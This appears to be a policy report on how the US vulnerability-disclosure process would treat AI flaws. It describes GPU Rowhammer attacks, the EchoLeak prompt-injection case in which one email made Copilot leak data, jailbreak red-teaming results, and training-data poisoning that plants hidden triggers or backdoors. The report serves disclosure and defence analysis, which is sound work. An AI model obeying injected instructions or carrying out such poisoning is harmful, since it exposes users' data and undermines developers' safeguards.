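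Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia acknowledged the report the next day. Nvidia released a patch and CVE identifiers on 4 August, 81 days after the report. Wiz published its account the same day but withheld details of the last step. Two days later, CISA assessed one of the three flaws and recorded no exploitation but a "total" technical impact, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025).

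If the NSA had found these flaws before Wiz, the current charter would have required it to submit them. They were weaknesses in an information system that threatened the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Neither Nvidia nor the public knew about them, and Triton is a commercial product that many businesses run. No exclusion applies. The closest is the one for misusing available features, because the attack used Triton's memory-sharing feature, but that feature lacked a check its designers plainly should have included, and Nvidia added a fix once it knew. This result doesn't depend on what a model is or whether a jailbreak harms information.

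The NSA would have had little time to benefit from secrecy. If it had submitted the flaws on 1 May 2025 and recommended disclosure, and no agency had objected, the deadline for warning Nvidia would have been 20 May, five days after Wiz's report. Other researchers were searching the same code. Five teams broke into Triton at Pwn2Own's Berlin contest on 15–17 May. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) records four successful attacks that used bugs Nvidia already knew about but had not patched, two on the first day and one on each of the next two days.

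The fifth team, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang, won the full prize with a chain of four bugs. An advisory from the Zero Day Initiative (2025), which runs the contest, also credits them with finding the leaky error message in Wiz's chain. According to the advisory, they reported it to Nvidia on 3 June, 19 days after Wiz did. Prize money had drawn many skilled people to one program, so the collision rate was probably much higher than for ordinary software. But valuable AI software attracts criminals and spies for similar reasons, and the 2026 contest produced more duplicates. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) records previously known bugs in successful attacks on Codex and on LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to models.

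AI software also changes quickly, so a secret flaw can disappear without anyone reporting it. Ventuzelo's team found its Ollama bug four weeks before the 2025 contest. Two weeks later, Ollama's developers removed it during a large rewrite of their code. By contrast, the zero-days in RAND's collection lasted about seven years on average. If flaws in AI software last only months, an agency gives up less by disclosing one than by disclosing a flaw in a router.

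### The Rowhammer attacks on Nvidia chips

Nvidia could remove the Triton flaws by changing code, but it can't do that for Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that researchers have known about for more than a decade. These chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. If a program reads one row enough times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighboring rows and some of their bits flip, even if the program has no permission to change them.

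*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such attack on a separate graphics chip, Nvidia's A6000. The attack produced only eight bit flips, but a single flip could reduce accuracy by 56 to 80 percent in each of the five image-recognition models tested. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which hold an exponent, as in scientific notation. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The attacker had to share the chip with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do.

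The researchers told Nvidia on 15 January 2025 and later told Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose cloud services might be affected. In July, Nvidia published a *Security Notice* (2025) instead of a patch. The notice calls Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue" (DRAM is the type of memory involved). Nvidia urged customers to switch on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the chip can repair a single flipped bit and detect two (The Hacker News, 2025). Error correction can slow the chip by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of its memory. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper that used Rowhammer to take over the whole computer, still assumed that error correction was off, citing two cloud providers that leave it off by default.

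Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then defeated the mitigation, error correction, in *GPUThor*. Their attack produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on Nvidia chips. With error correction off, they counted 387 cases across four models of graphics card in which two flips landed in the same 16-byte group, and two cases in which three did. Error correction can't repair either kind, and it may miscorrect a triple flip without raising an alarm. With error correction on, the team took full control of a computer containing an A6000. The attack didn't work on the cards they tried with high-bandwidth memory, the type in Nvidia's main data-center chips, so it doesn't yet threaten the largest training clusters.

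The team told Nvidia on 29 April 2026 and accepted an embargo until 25 August. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, summarized Nvidia's advice for its members. Nobody had assigned a CVE identifier, and a driver update would not fully fix the problem. Nvidia advised owners to keep error correction on, but also to restrict the chip's access to the rest of the computer, watch for unusual memory errors and review who shares each chip. The researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

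The general Rowhammer weakness was already public, as an agency that had discovered GPUThor first might have argued, but Nvidia didn't know that this version of the attack defeated the protection it was recommending. The report let Nvidia correct its advice, so GPUThor passes the test of whether disclosure would let the vendor do anything new. Customers who had relied on error correction alone could add other protections or stop sharing chips with strangers. A grant involving CSE, the Canadian spy agency, partly funded the work. Once the researchers had told Nvidia, CSE could no longer choose to keep the flaw secret from the company, whatever its own rules say about flaws in chips.

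### How often open-source AI projects fix reported flaws

Even when a patch is possible, someone has to write it, and much AI software comes from open-source projects, some of which have few maintainers. Ayala and Garcia's *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* draws on 6,427 reports from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in such projects and pays maintainers to fix them. Of the AI flaws with a severity rating, 49.5 percent remained unfixed after disclosure, whereas maintainers had fixed 99.7 percent of the flaws in other software.

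The gap probably exaggerates the difference that AI makes. The reports on other software date from September 2021 to September 2023 and the AI reports from September 2023 to February 2025, so maintainers had more time to fix the non-AI flaws. The platform also changed owners in 2023 and began to specialize in AI, which may have changed the mix of projects and how closely anyone followed up. The results are preliminary and come from one platform. The accompanying poster gives the unfixed share of non-AI flaws as 0.03 percent, a tenth of what the main text implies.

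Ayala and Garcia attribute the low fix rate to the difficulty of developing patches for AI software. A shortage of time or staff in young projects seems a likelier cause, although the study didn't test for it. The most common flaw, at 11.3 percent, lets an outsider reach files beyond the folder a program is supposed to use, and the next is weak control over who can do what. Programmers have fixed such mistakes in ordinary web software for decades.

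The board can't assume that telling an AI project about a flaw will get it fixed. If the project publishes the flaw without a patch, attackers learn about it while users remain exposed. An agency could reduce this risk by sending a proposed patch with its report. Users may also miss the warning. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4 percent of the AI flaws with CVE identifiers were missing from the National Vulnerability Database, so alerts did not reach every affected project.

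### Shared code, private systems and foreign users

A flaw in a popular library affects every product that includes the library, and often nobody has a full list of those products. An agency submitting a flaw to the VEP is supposed to list the affected products. It can name the library, but it may not know which AI companies use it in their own systems. If the government tells only the library's maintainers, those companies have to wait for a patch and then hurry to install it, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely.

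The companies may also disagree about how serious the flaw is. The *GPUBreach* researchers told Nvidia first, then Google, Amazon and Microsoft. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that Google paid them $600, although it sometimes pays $43,000 for a severe flaw in its Chrome browser. Coding assistants may make flaws harder to trace. Trend Micro warns that they write similar code for unrelated projects, which can then contain the same mistake without sharing a library or a maintainer.

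Developers also write software they never sell, such as the programs that control who can copy a model's weights. The charter's definition covers information systems in general, so a bug in one of these programs could qualify. But the VEP exists for flaws that affect both the United States and its adversaries, and a private system usually belongs to only one side. If the developer is American, there is little to debate, because the government gains almost nothing from leaving the company's weights exposed. If the developer works for a hostile state, disclosure would protect only that developer.

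The charter also excludes poorly configured devices, which can be serious weaknesses in private systems. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, lists misconfigured cloud services among the ways spies could steal model weights. Under the exclusion, an agency that noticed an AI company's badly configured storage server might have no duty to submit the problem for review. The agency could still warn the company, but the VEP wouldn't require it to consider doing so.

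The choice is hardest for software that both American companies and their foreign rivals use. Anyone can download Triton, and two days after Nvidia released the patch, China's national vulnerability database, CNNVD (2025), listed one of the flaws that Wiz had found. Russia's database has a Triton entry with the same date, according to an index page for Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025). These listings are weak evidence of how many people use Triton in either country, since such databases routinely copy foreign entries. Still, a secret flaw in Triton could plausibly let an American agency copy a foreign military's model or alter its responses, which is the best reason not to disclose one.

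The same flaw would expose American AI companies, whose weights are among the most valuable targets for foreign spies, so the United States has more to lose from a shared flaw than most of its rivals do. The contest results also suggest that others may soon find the flaw. An agency that discloses one flaw may also find another. Nvidia was still fixing Triton flaws in August 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026). When flaws are plentiful, the agency loses less by disclosing each one, but each patch also protects users less. On balance, these considerations favor disclosure for serving software that American companies widely use, but they could favor secrecy for a program that few of them run, such as one that a Chinese company wrote for Chinese chips.

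## Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Nvidia fixed the Triton flaws by changing the code around the model, but jailbreaks and prompt injection exploit what the model itself has learned. These two attacks differ in whom they harm and how, and only prompt injection closely resembles the flaws that the VEP usually handles. People often treat them as one problem because both use text to make a model do something its developer didn't want, and developers use some of the same defenses against both.

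### Attackers and victims

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Suppose a criminal gets a hosted model to help plan how to hack into a water company's computers, even though the developer trained it to refuse such requests. The water company and its customers suffer the harm, although they may never have used the model.

In prompt injection, the user is the victim. When an assistant forwards private files to a stranger, the failure is that it followed an outsider's instructions. Sending files is one of its normal functions, and it has given no dangerous advice.

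The two flaws are also useful to a spy agency in different ways. An injection flaw in a popular assistant gives access to other people's data, much as a flaw in a router does. A jailbreak of an American model mostly gives an American agency help that it could probably get by asking the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a version of the same model with looser restrictions that Anthropic offers to vetted organizations. OpenAI has similar programs for security and biology researchers. An American agency that finds a jailbreak therefore has little reason to save it for its own use, and its main concern will be who else might find it.

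### Harm to information

Prompt injection can damage integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. An injected instruction can make an assistant change the account number on an invoice or delete files its user needs.

A jailbreak usually doesn't threaten the information of the model's customers, though some jailbreaks make a model repeat private details from its training data. Someone could also argue that any jailbreak useful for hacking threatens information, because a criminal may use the model's help to steal, for example, a water company's records. But by that standard, every hacking manual would count as a vulnerability. The criminal would still need a weakness in the water company's network, and that weakness is what an equities process would normally review.

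AI vendors make roughly the same distinction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it. Only 3 of the 11 that took a position on jailbreaks accepted them, while all nine that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted it. These numbers are small because most vendors' policies don't mention AI, but they fit a pattern in which vendors usually accept a flaw described by the harm it does to information, whatever its cause.

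### EchoLeak, an injection flaw with a CVE identifier

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on an organization's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could use a single email to steal this data, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The email contained instructions for Copilot, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, the attack got past a filter Microsoft had built to detect injected instructions, then past several ordinary web-security controls.

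Microsoft released a fix in May, according to Positive Technologies' database entry *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025). On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News reported the next day that customers didn't have to do anything and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. The repair took about four months, longer than the 81 days Nvidia needed for Triton, but it reached every customer at once because Microsoft runs the service.

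EchoLeak scored 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard formula that combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. EchoLeak was easy to exploit because the attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. The scorers rated the harm to confidentiality high, to integrity low and to availability nil. A flaw that causes none of these harms gets a score of zero, however easy it is to exploit, so a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon could score zero.

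If the NSA had found EchoLeak before Aim Security did, it would have had to submit the flaw to the VEP. Copilot is an information system, the flaw exposed confidential information, and Microsoft knew about prompt injection in general but not about this route through its product. The exclusion for systems with no inherent security features doesn't apply, because the attack defeated several that Copilot had. Telling Microsoft would also have been useful, since it closed the route once it knew.

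Microsoft did not remove the underlying weakness. Willison describes EchoLeak as a variant of an attack already seen in about a dozen products. He argues that the danger arises whenever a system can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and has some way to send information out. A year later, researchers at the security firm Varonis found SearchLeak, another way to steal data through Copilot, which required one click on a link to Microsoft's own website. Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824, according to The Next Web. The company rated it critical but scored it only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, as The Hacker News reported in June 2026. The agencies can treat each such route as a separate flaw, and the vendor can usually close it, though others will follow.

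### Why neither can be fully removed

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should and shouldn't answer. From these examples, the model learns an approximate boundary between the two kinds of request, which it has to apply to requests it has never seen. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that better training data can sharpen this boundary but that no model generalizes perfectly. Some dangerous requests will always end up on the permitted side, and a jailbreak is a way of finding them. The filters around the model have the same limitation because they also learn from examples.

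A developer can make a model refuse more requests, but it will then refuse more legitimate users. Security engineers and biologists are affected most, because their ordinary questions resemble an attacker's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users.

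Even a well-placed boundary doesn't stop every misuse. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, attacked Fable 5.1 for Anthropic and reported 11 possible breaks, but a review found that Anthropic's rules permit every request involved. In four sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The testers hadn't defeated a restriction, so the charter's exclusion for misusing available features would probably apply.

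Prompt injection persists for a similar reason. Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over any in the material they read, but models learn this priority from examples, as they learn refusals, so it is also approximate. Ignoring every instruction in an email would be safer, but it would make an assistant much less useful, because a user may well want it to do what a colleague's message asks.

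For a conventional bug such as Triton's missing check, the vendor can add the check and confirm that it works for every possible input. No one can do the same for a large language model. OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model. In a statement quoted by 0DIN, which catalogs jailbreaks, Anthropic says it suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to them.

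### What developers do instead

Since developers can't remove the weakness, they try to make it hard to exploit and limit the damage when someone succeeds. OpenAI, for example, uses several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. While the model answers a riskier request, another program monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer if that activity looks suspicious. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer. A fast filter also scans every conversation for content about biology or hacking, and passes anything relevant to a slower model that compares it with OpenAI's rules.

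In tests with deliberately difficult examples, the two-stage filter caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6 percent of the hacking cases. It missed about one hacking case in five, but OpenAI's defense relies on serious attacks needing many steps. OpenAI estimates that useful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack needs 50 exchanges, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that all 50 get through is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 percent. A universal jailbreak defeats this defense because the exchanges are no longer independent. If it works once, it is likely to keep working. Developers therefore worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work for a single question.

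Developers can reduce the harm from prompt injection by limiting what the assistant can do. Reddy and Gujral recommend giving it access only to what a task requires, keeping trusted and untrusted text apart, and controlling where it can send data. A developer can also make the assistant ask its user before it takes a risky step. These measures help even when the model obeys an injected instruction, for example by preventing it from leaking data to strangers. They are ordinary software controls and the main reason a vendor can fix an injection flaw more easily than a jailbreak.

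Training has helped too. On OpenAI's tests of known injection attacks through search and similar tools, its models' scores rose from 0.42 out of 1 for GPT-5.1 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later tested "dots", agents that work continuously and read their users' email, by sending them 16,600 malicious emails written by an attacking model. None of the emails succeeded, and neither did any of 2,638 further attempts in which the attacking model refined an email after seeing why the last one had failed.

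If the 16,600 trials were independent, they would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 5,500 such emails succeed. A rate near that limit would still be useful to a criminal who sends millions. All the trials used one automated attacker, and human attackers may find methods it did not try. OpenAI released the agents while still working on known vulnerabilities, which it considered hard to exploit.

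### How long it takes to find a jailbreak

Developers hire specialists to attack their models before release, a practice called red-teaming. Government institutes, most prominently Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also red-team models by agreement with the developers. The main results from 2026, reported by CNAS, OpenAI and Anthropic, vary widely.

| Date | System | Testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
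| January | Anthropic's safeguards | Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, within six hours | A universal jailbreak |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | UK AISI, hours to days | A jailbreak for single exchanges, later extended to long agent tasks |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | UK AISI, often within hours | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round |
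| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak |

Part of the variation comes from differences in the attackers' access. When testing GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the monitoring model's reasoning, and could see immediately which messages the filters had flagged. Criminals lack this access, so they would probably need longer. Attack methods also improved after January. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger one that needs only a model's responses, not access to its internals. The January testers did find jailbreaks that were not universal. The September result is weaker evidence than it may look, because 74 hours of work by one contractor can't rule out a jailbreak that a better-equipped team would find.

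Over a longer period, jailbreaks have become harder to find. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that UK AISI had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold increase in expert effort between two models released six months apart, probably the same comparison. 0DIN tried its catalog of jailbreaks on three successive Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although it had less time to test Fable 5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

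Davies found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes gains in resistance to the engineering effort developers put into safeguards. Models from companies that make less effort are easier to jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public methods.

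These figures suggest that the jailbreaks an agency might keep secret are usually common and short-lived. If experts can find one in a working day, a foreign intelligence service can probably find its own. The developer may also find the agency's jailbreak and block it, even if nobody reports it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue after release.

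### Vendors' reporting channels

Piao and colleagues selected 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and tracked changes to their policies until August 2025. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 of the vendors (36 percent). Only 48 of the 264 (18 percent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers may have missed some channels, but they checked at least three sources for each vendor, so an outsider trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

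The companies that build models did better. Only 8 percent of them had no channel, and 48 percent mentioned AI flaws. Among vendors of data-science and machine learning platforms, 68 percent had no channel. A policy that doesn't mention AI flaws doesn't necessarily exclude them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it had fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

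Among vendors that exclude AI flaws, eight wanted proof of a real effect on security, seven regarded the behavior as expected, and five complained that researchers couldn't reproduce the results reliably. This last difficulty is common because models may answer the same request differently each time. OpenAI said it excludes such flaws because they are not standalone problems it can fix directly.

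Google rejected jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because fully mitigating it "may be completely infeasible". The first reason fairly describes the harm to information, since a user who jailbreaks a chatbot doesn't gain access to anyone else's account. But it leaves out third parties such as the water company, whom refusal training is meant to protect.

The second reason is flawed because stopping a particular jailbreak does not require removing every one. Google has also argued that the work "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers reporting tools built into its products to a disclosure program. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, and Gleave, who leads the testing organization FAR.AI, reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

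OpenAI's results support them. Under its best automated universal jailbreak, GPT-5.6 solved 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI added further protections, it solved none. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. However, UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones, so Google is right that reports won't end the problem.

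Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two built-in tools, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content and a form for reporting illegal content. The button produces no acknowledgment, and the form carries a warning that Google may take no action. Neither lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

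The two suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a company that records a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for that reason.

### Non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. OpenAI's covers all prompts, responses and findings.

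Companies have a good reason for some secrecy, because a published jailbreak helps criminals until the developer blocks it. But coordinated disclosure usually sets an embargo of a few months, while these agreements have no end date. It is also unclear whether a researcher who has signed one may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic has shown that an open reporting channel is possible. After a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, the company began letting anyone report jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking, without requiring an agreement. Researchers can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected vendors. The program doesn't pay researchers or cover jailbreaks related to weapons.

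The agreements also affect what reaches the VEP. A researcher who has signed one may be unable to tell the government about a jailbreak without violating the agreement, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to add an exception for governments. Officials could then learn of the jailbreak, but the Equities Review Board would rarely need to decide whether to tell the original company, which would already know. The board might still have to decide whether to tell other companies whose models are vulnerable. But the charter exempts flaws that the government obtains under a non-disclosure agreement, so the jailbreak might never reach the board if an agency had to accept the researcher's confidentiality terms to receive the report.

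### Disclosing a jailbreak the government holds

An agency that decided to disclose a jailbreak of a hosted model would tell the model's developer and any other developer whose model had the same weakness. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can add its own filters but usually can't change the model. For a prompt injection flaw, the agency should first tell the company that makes the assistant, because that company controls what the assistant can read and send. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies pass relevant reports on to the model's developer.

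The NSA could pass a jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic through CAISI. Both companies would probably accept the report, since they already take jailbreaks from governments. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of its models with some restrictions removed, and to the reasoning of its monitoring models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI and CAISI for attacking versions of Anthropic's safeguards.

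Other developers are less predictable. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their public disclosure programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They would probably pay more attention to a call from the NSA than to an email from a researcher, but there is no public record of how they have responded to such a call. If a smaller vendor has no reporting channel, the agency might spend much of the charter's seven business days finding someone to notify.

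A developer that accepts a report may still dispute its findings. Soon after Fable 5's release, Anthropic denied that one hacker's claimed jailbreak was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. The VEP gives the government no power to require those updates.

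To persuade a skeptical developer, the agency would probably have to hand over the working input and the model's responses. The developer needs them to reproduce the jailbreak and to train its filters. A criminal would want the same material, so the agency would need a secure channel to the people who maintain the safeguards. Neither a thumbs-down button nor a general safety mailbox provides one.

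## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

An agency that reports a jailbreak can usually assume that the developer wants to stop it. It can't assume this about a backdoor, because the developer may have planted it. An agency may also know of a backdoor that neither the developer nor any customer would find by using the model.

### How a trigger gets into a model

If an attacker adds training documents in which an unusual phrase always comes before a certain kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. The phrase hardly ever appears in other documents, so the model behaves almost normally when the phrase is absent. The attacker can later trigger the behavior by typing the phrase or hiding it in a file that the model will read.

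An insider or an intruder can also add examples to the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or change the weights directly. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Performance tests tend to reveal sabotage but may miss subversion. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese agents in 2028 poisoning an American coding assistant so that it writes subtly insecure code only when it detects signs of American software. The agents could hide this from the developer's testers by also requiring a second trigger, such as the name of a particular company.

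If the trigger is a string of ten random lowercase letters, there are 26<sup>10</sup>, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. A tester who tried a million of them would have about a 1 in 141 million chance of hitting the right one. Even a tester who entered the right string might see only code with a small mistake, which models often produce without any backdoor.

### How few documents an attacker needs

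Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. That would make larger models safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

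The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models were generally trained on more text, up to about 260 billion tokens (the fragments into which a model divides text) for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted each model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

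The team measured the attack's success by comparing how unpredictable a model's text was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 on this measure meant that the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data.

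The team also planted a more dangerous backdoor than the one that produced gibberish. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. In effect, the trigger was a universal jailbreak planted in advance. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, a backdoor made a model switch from English to German. More training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

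The leading models of 2026 are much larger than any in the study, so 250 documents might not be enough for them. But size alone probably doesn't protect them. Banerjee and Aarne cite a comparison of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behavior faster from small amounts of poisoned data. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters, which the 250-document study did not test.

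Someone may already have done this. Banerjee and Aarne report that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text later let users bypass R1's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but the attack required only one person and no access to DeepSeek's computers.

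### What testers can detect

If standard cryptography is secure, no one can detect certain backdoors in any practical amount of time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves this for classifiers in two settings. In one, the tester can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. An attacker can add to any classifier a hidden check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model misbehaves only when its input carries a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor.

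In the other setting, the tester can also examine the weights and the training data, but an attacker can still hide a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. The proof of this covers only certain simple training algorithms, not the usual way of training a language model.

A later result is more encouraging for defenders. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a secret key can't protect a backdoor planted through poisoning alone, because the model had to learn the rule behind the trigger from examples, and a defender with similar examples can learn it too. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without, and the resulting model responds correctly to at least 95 percent of each kind. A defender who has 1,000 similar examples can repeat the attacker's training and get a copy that recognizes the trigger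 about as well.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. When the trigger followed a simple secret rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When the rule was one that cryptographers consider hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The proof helps only a defender who already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from investigating an attack. It doesn't help anyone find out whether a model has a backdoor. It also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights, where a secret key can stay hidden.

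An agency is therefore unlikely to find a well-made backdoor by routine testing. It is more likely to learn of one from a defector, an intercepted message or a break-in at the organization responsible, which makes disclosure riskier. When the NSA reports a bug in a router, the vendor can believe that an analyst found it by studying the router. But if the agency reports a trigger that nobody could have found by testing, whoever planted the backdoor will know there is a leak.

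### A data source that anyone can poison

An agency may learn of a weakness that would let someone plant a backdoor before anyone has planted one. Suppose the NSA finds that anyone can alter a large public collection of text that many AI developers train on, because the website that hosts it doesn't properly check who is making changes.

This flaw easily fits the charter's definition because it lets outsiders damage the integrity of information. Developers know that people can tamper with public text, but they don't know about this specific flaw. Disclosing it would be useful because the website could add the missing check and developers could discard recent changes.

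The charter's idea of a single vendor fits this case less well. The website's owner can fix the website, but that doesn't repair models already trained on the altered text. To protect those models' users, the government would also have to warn the models' developers, including those with no connection to the website.

An agency would keep such a flaw secret mainly to poison a foreign rival's models. But it couldn't control who trained on the documents it put in a public collection. American developers collect much of the same text, and the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that their huge training sets would not dilute the poison. The case for secrecy would be stronger if only a foreign army's contractor used the collection, but it is hard to see a good argument for secrecy when everyone uses the text.

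### A backdoor that someone else planted

Suppose instead that the NSA learns that foreign spies have bribed a contractor to plant a backdoor in an American company's hosted model, and that neither the company nor the public knows about it. The NSA would have to submit the backdoor because none of the charter's exclusions applies. A planted backdoor is not a normal feature, a poor configuration or the absence of security by design.

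The case for disclosure is stronger than for an ordinary zero-day. A rival created this flaw, so officials can't defend secrecy, as they often do, by arguing that rivals probably haven't found it. The NSA may also lose little by disclosing the backdoor, because if the trigger depends on a secret key, the agency might know about the backdoor without being able to use it. Once told, the company could block the known triggers, remove the contractor and retrain the model from a clean earlier version.

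An agency could still have a good reason to wait, because watching who uses the trigger might help it identify the spies or learn what they want. That could justify a short delay, but the company's customers stay exposed to someone known to be hostile for as long as the agency watches.

If the company planted the backdoor itself, the charter, read literally, treats the backdoor as publicly known because the company knows about it. This excludes it from review even though no customer has heard of it. The rule makes sense only if vendors try to fix the flaws they know about.

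If an American company has built a coding assistant on the suspect model, an agency could avoid this result by treating the assistant as a separate product whose vendor doesn't know about the backdoor. But an agency that wanted to avoid the Equities Review Board could choose the literal reading.

### A backdoor that the government planted

An agency might plant a backdoor in a foreign model to spy on its users or to make the model fail in a war. The charter is better read as leaving such a backdoor outside the VEP, because the process covers newly discovered flaws and an agency doesn't discover a backdoor it planted itself. However, the charter's definition of a vulnerability applies regardless of who caused the weakness.

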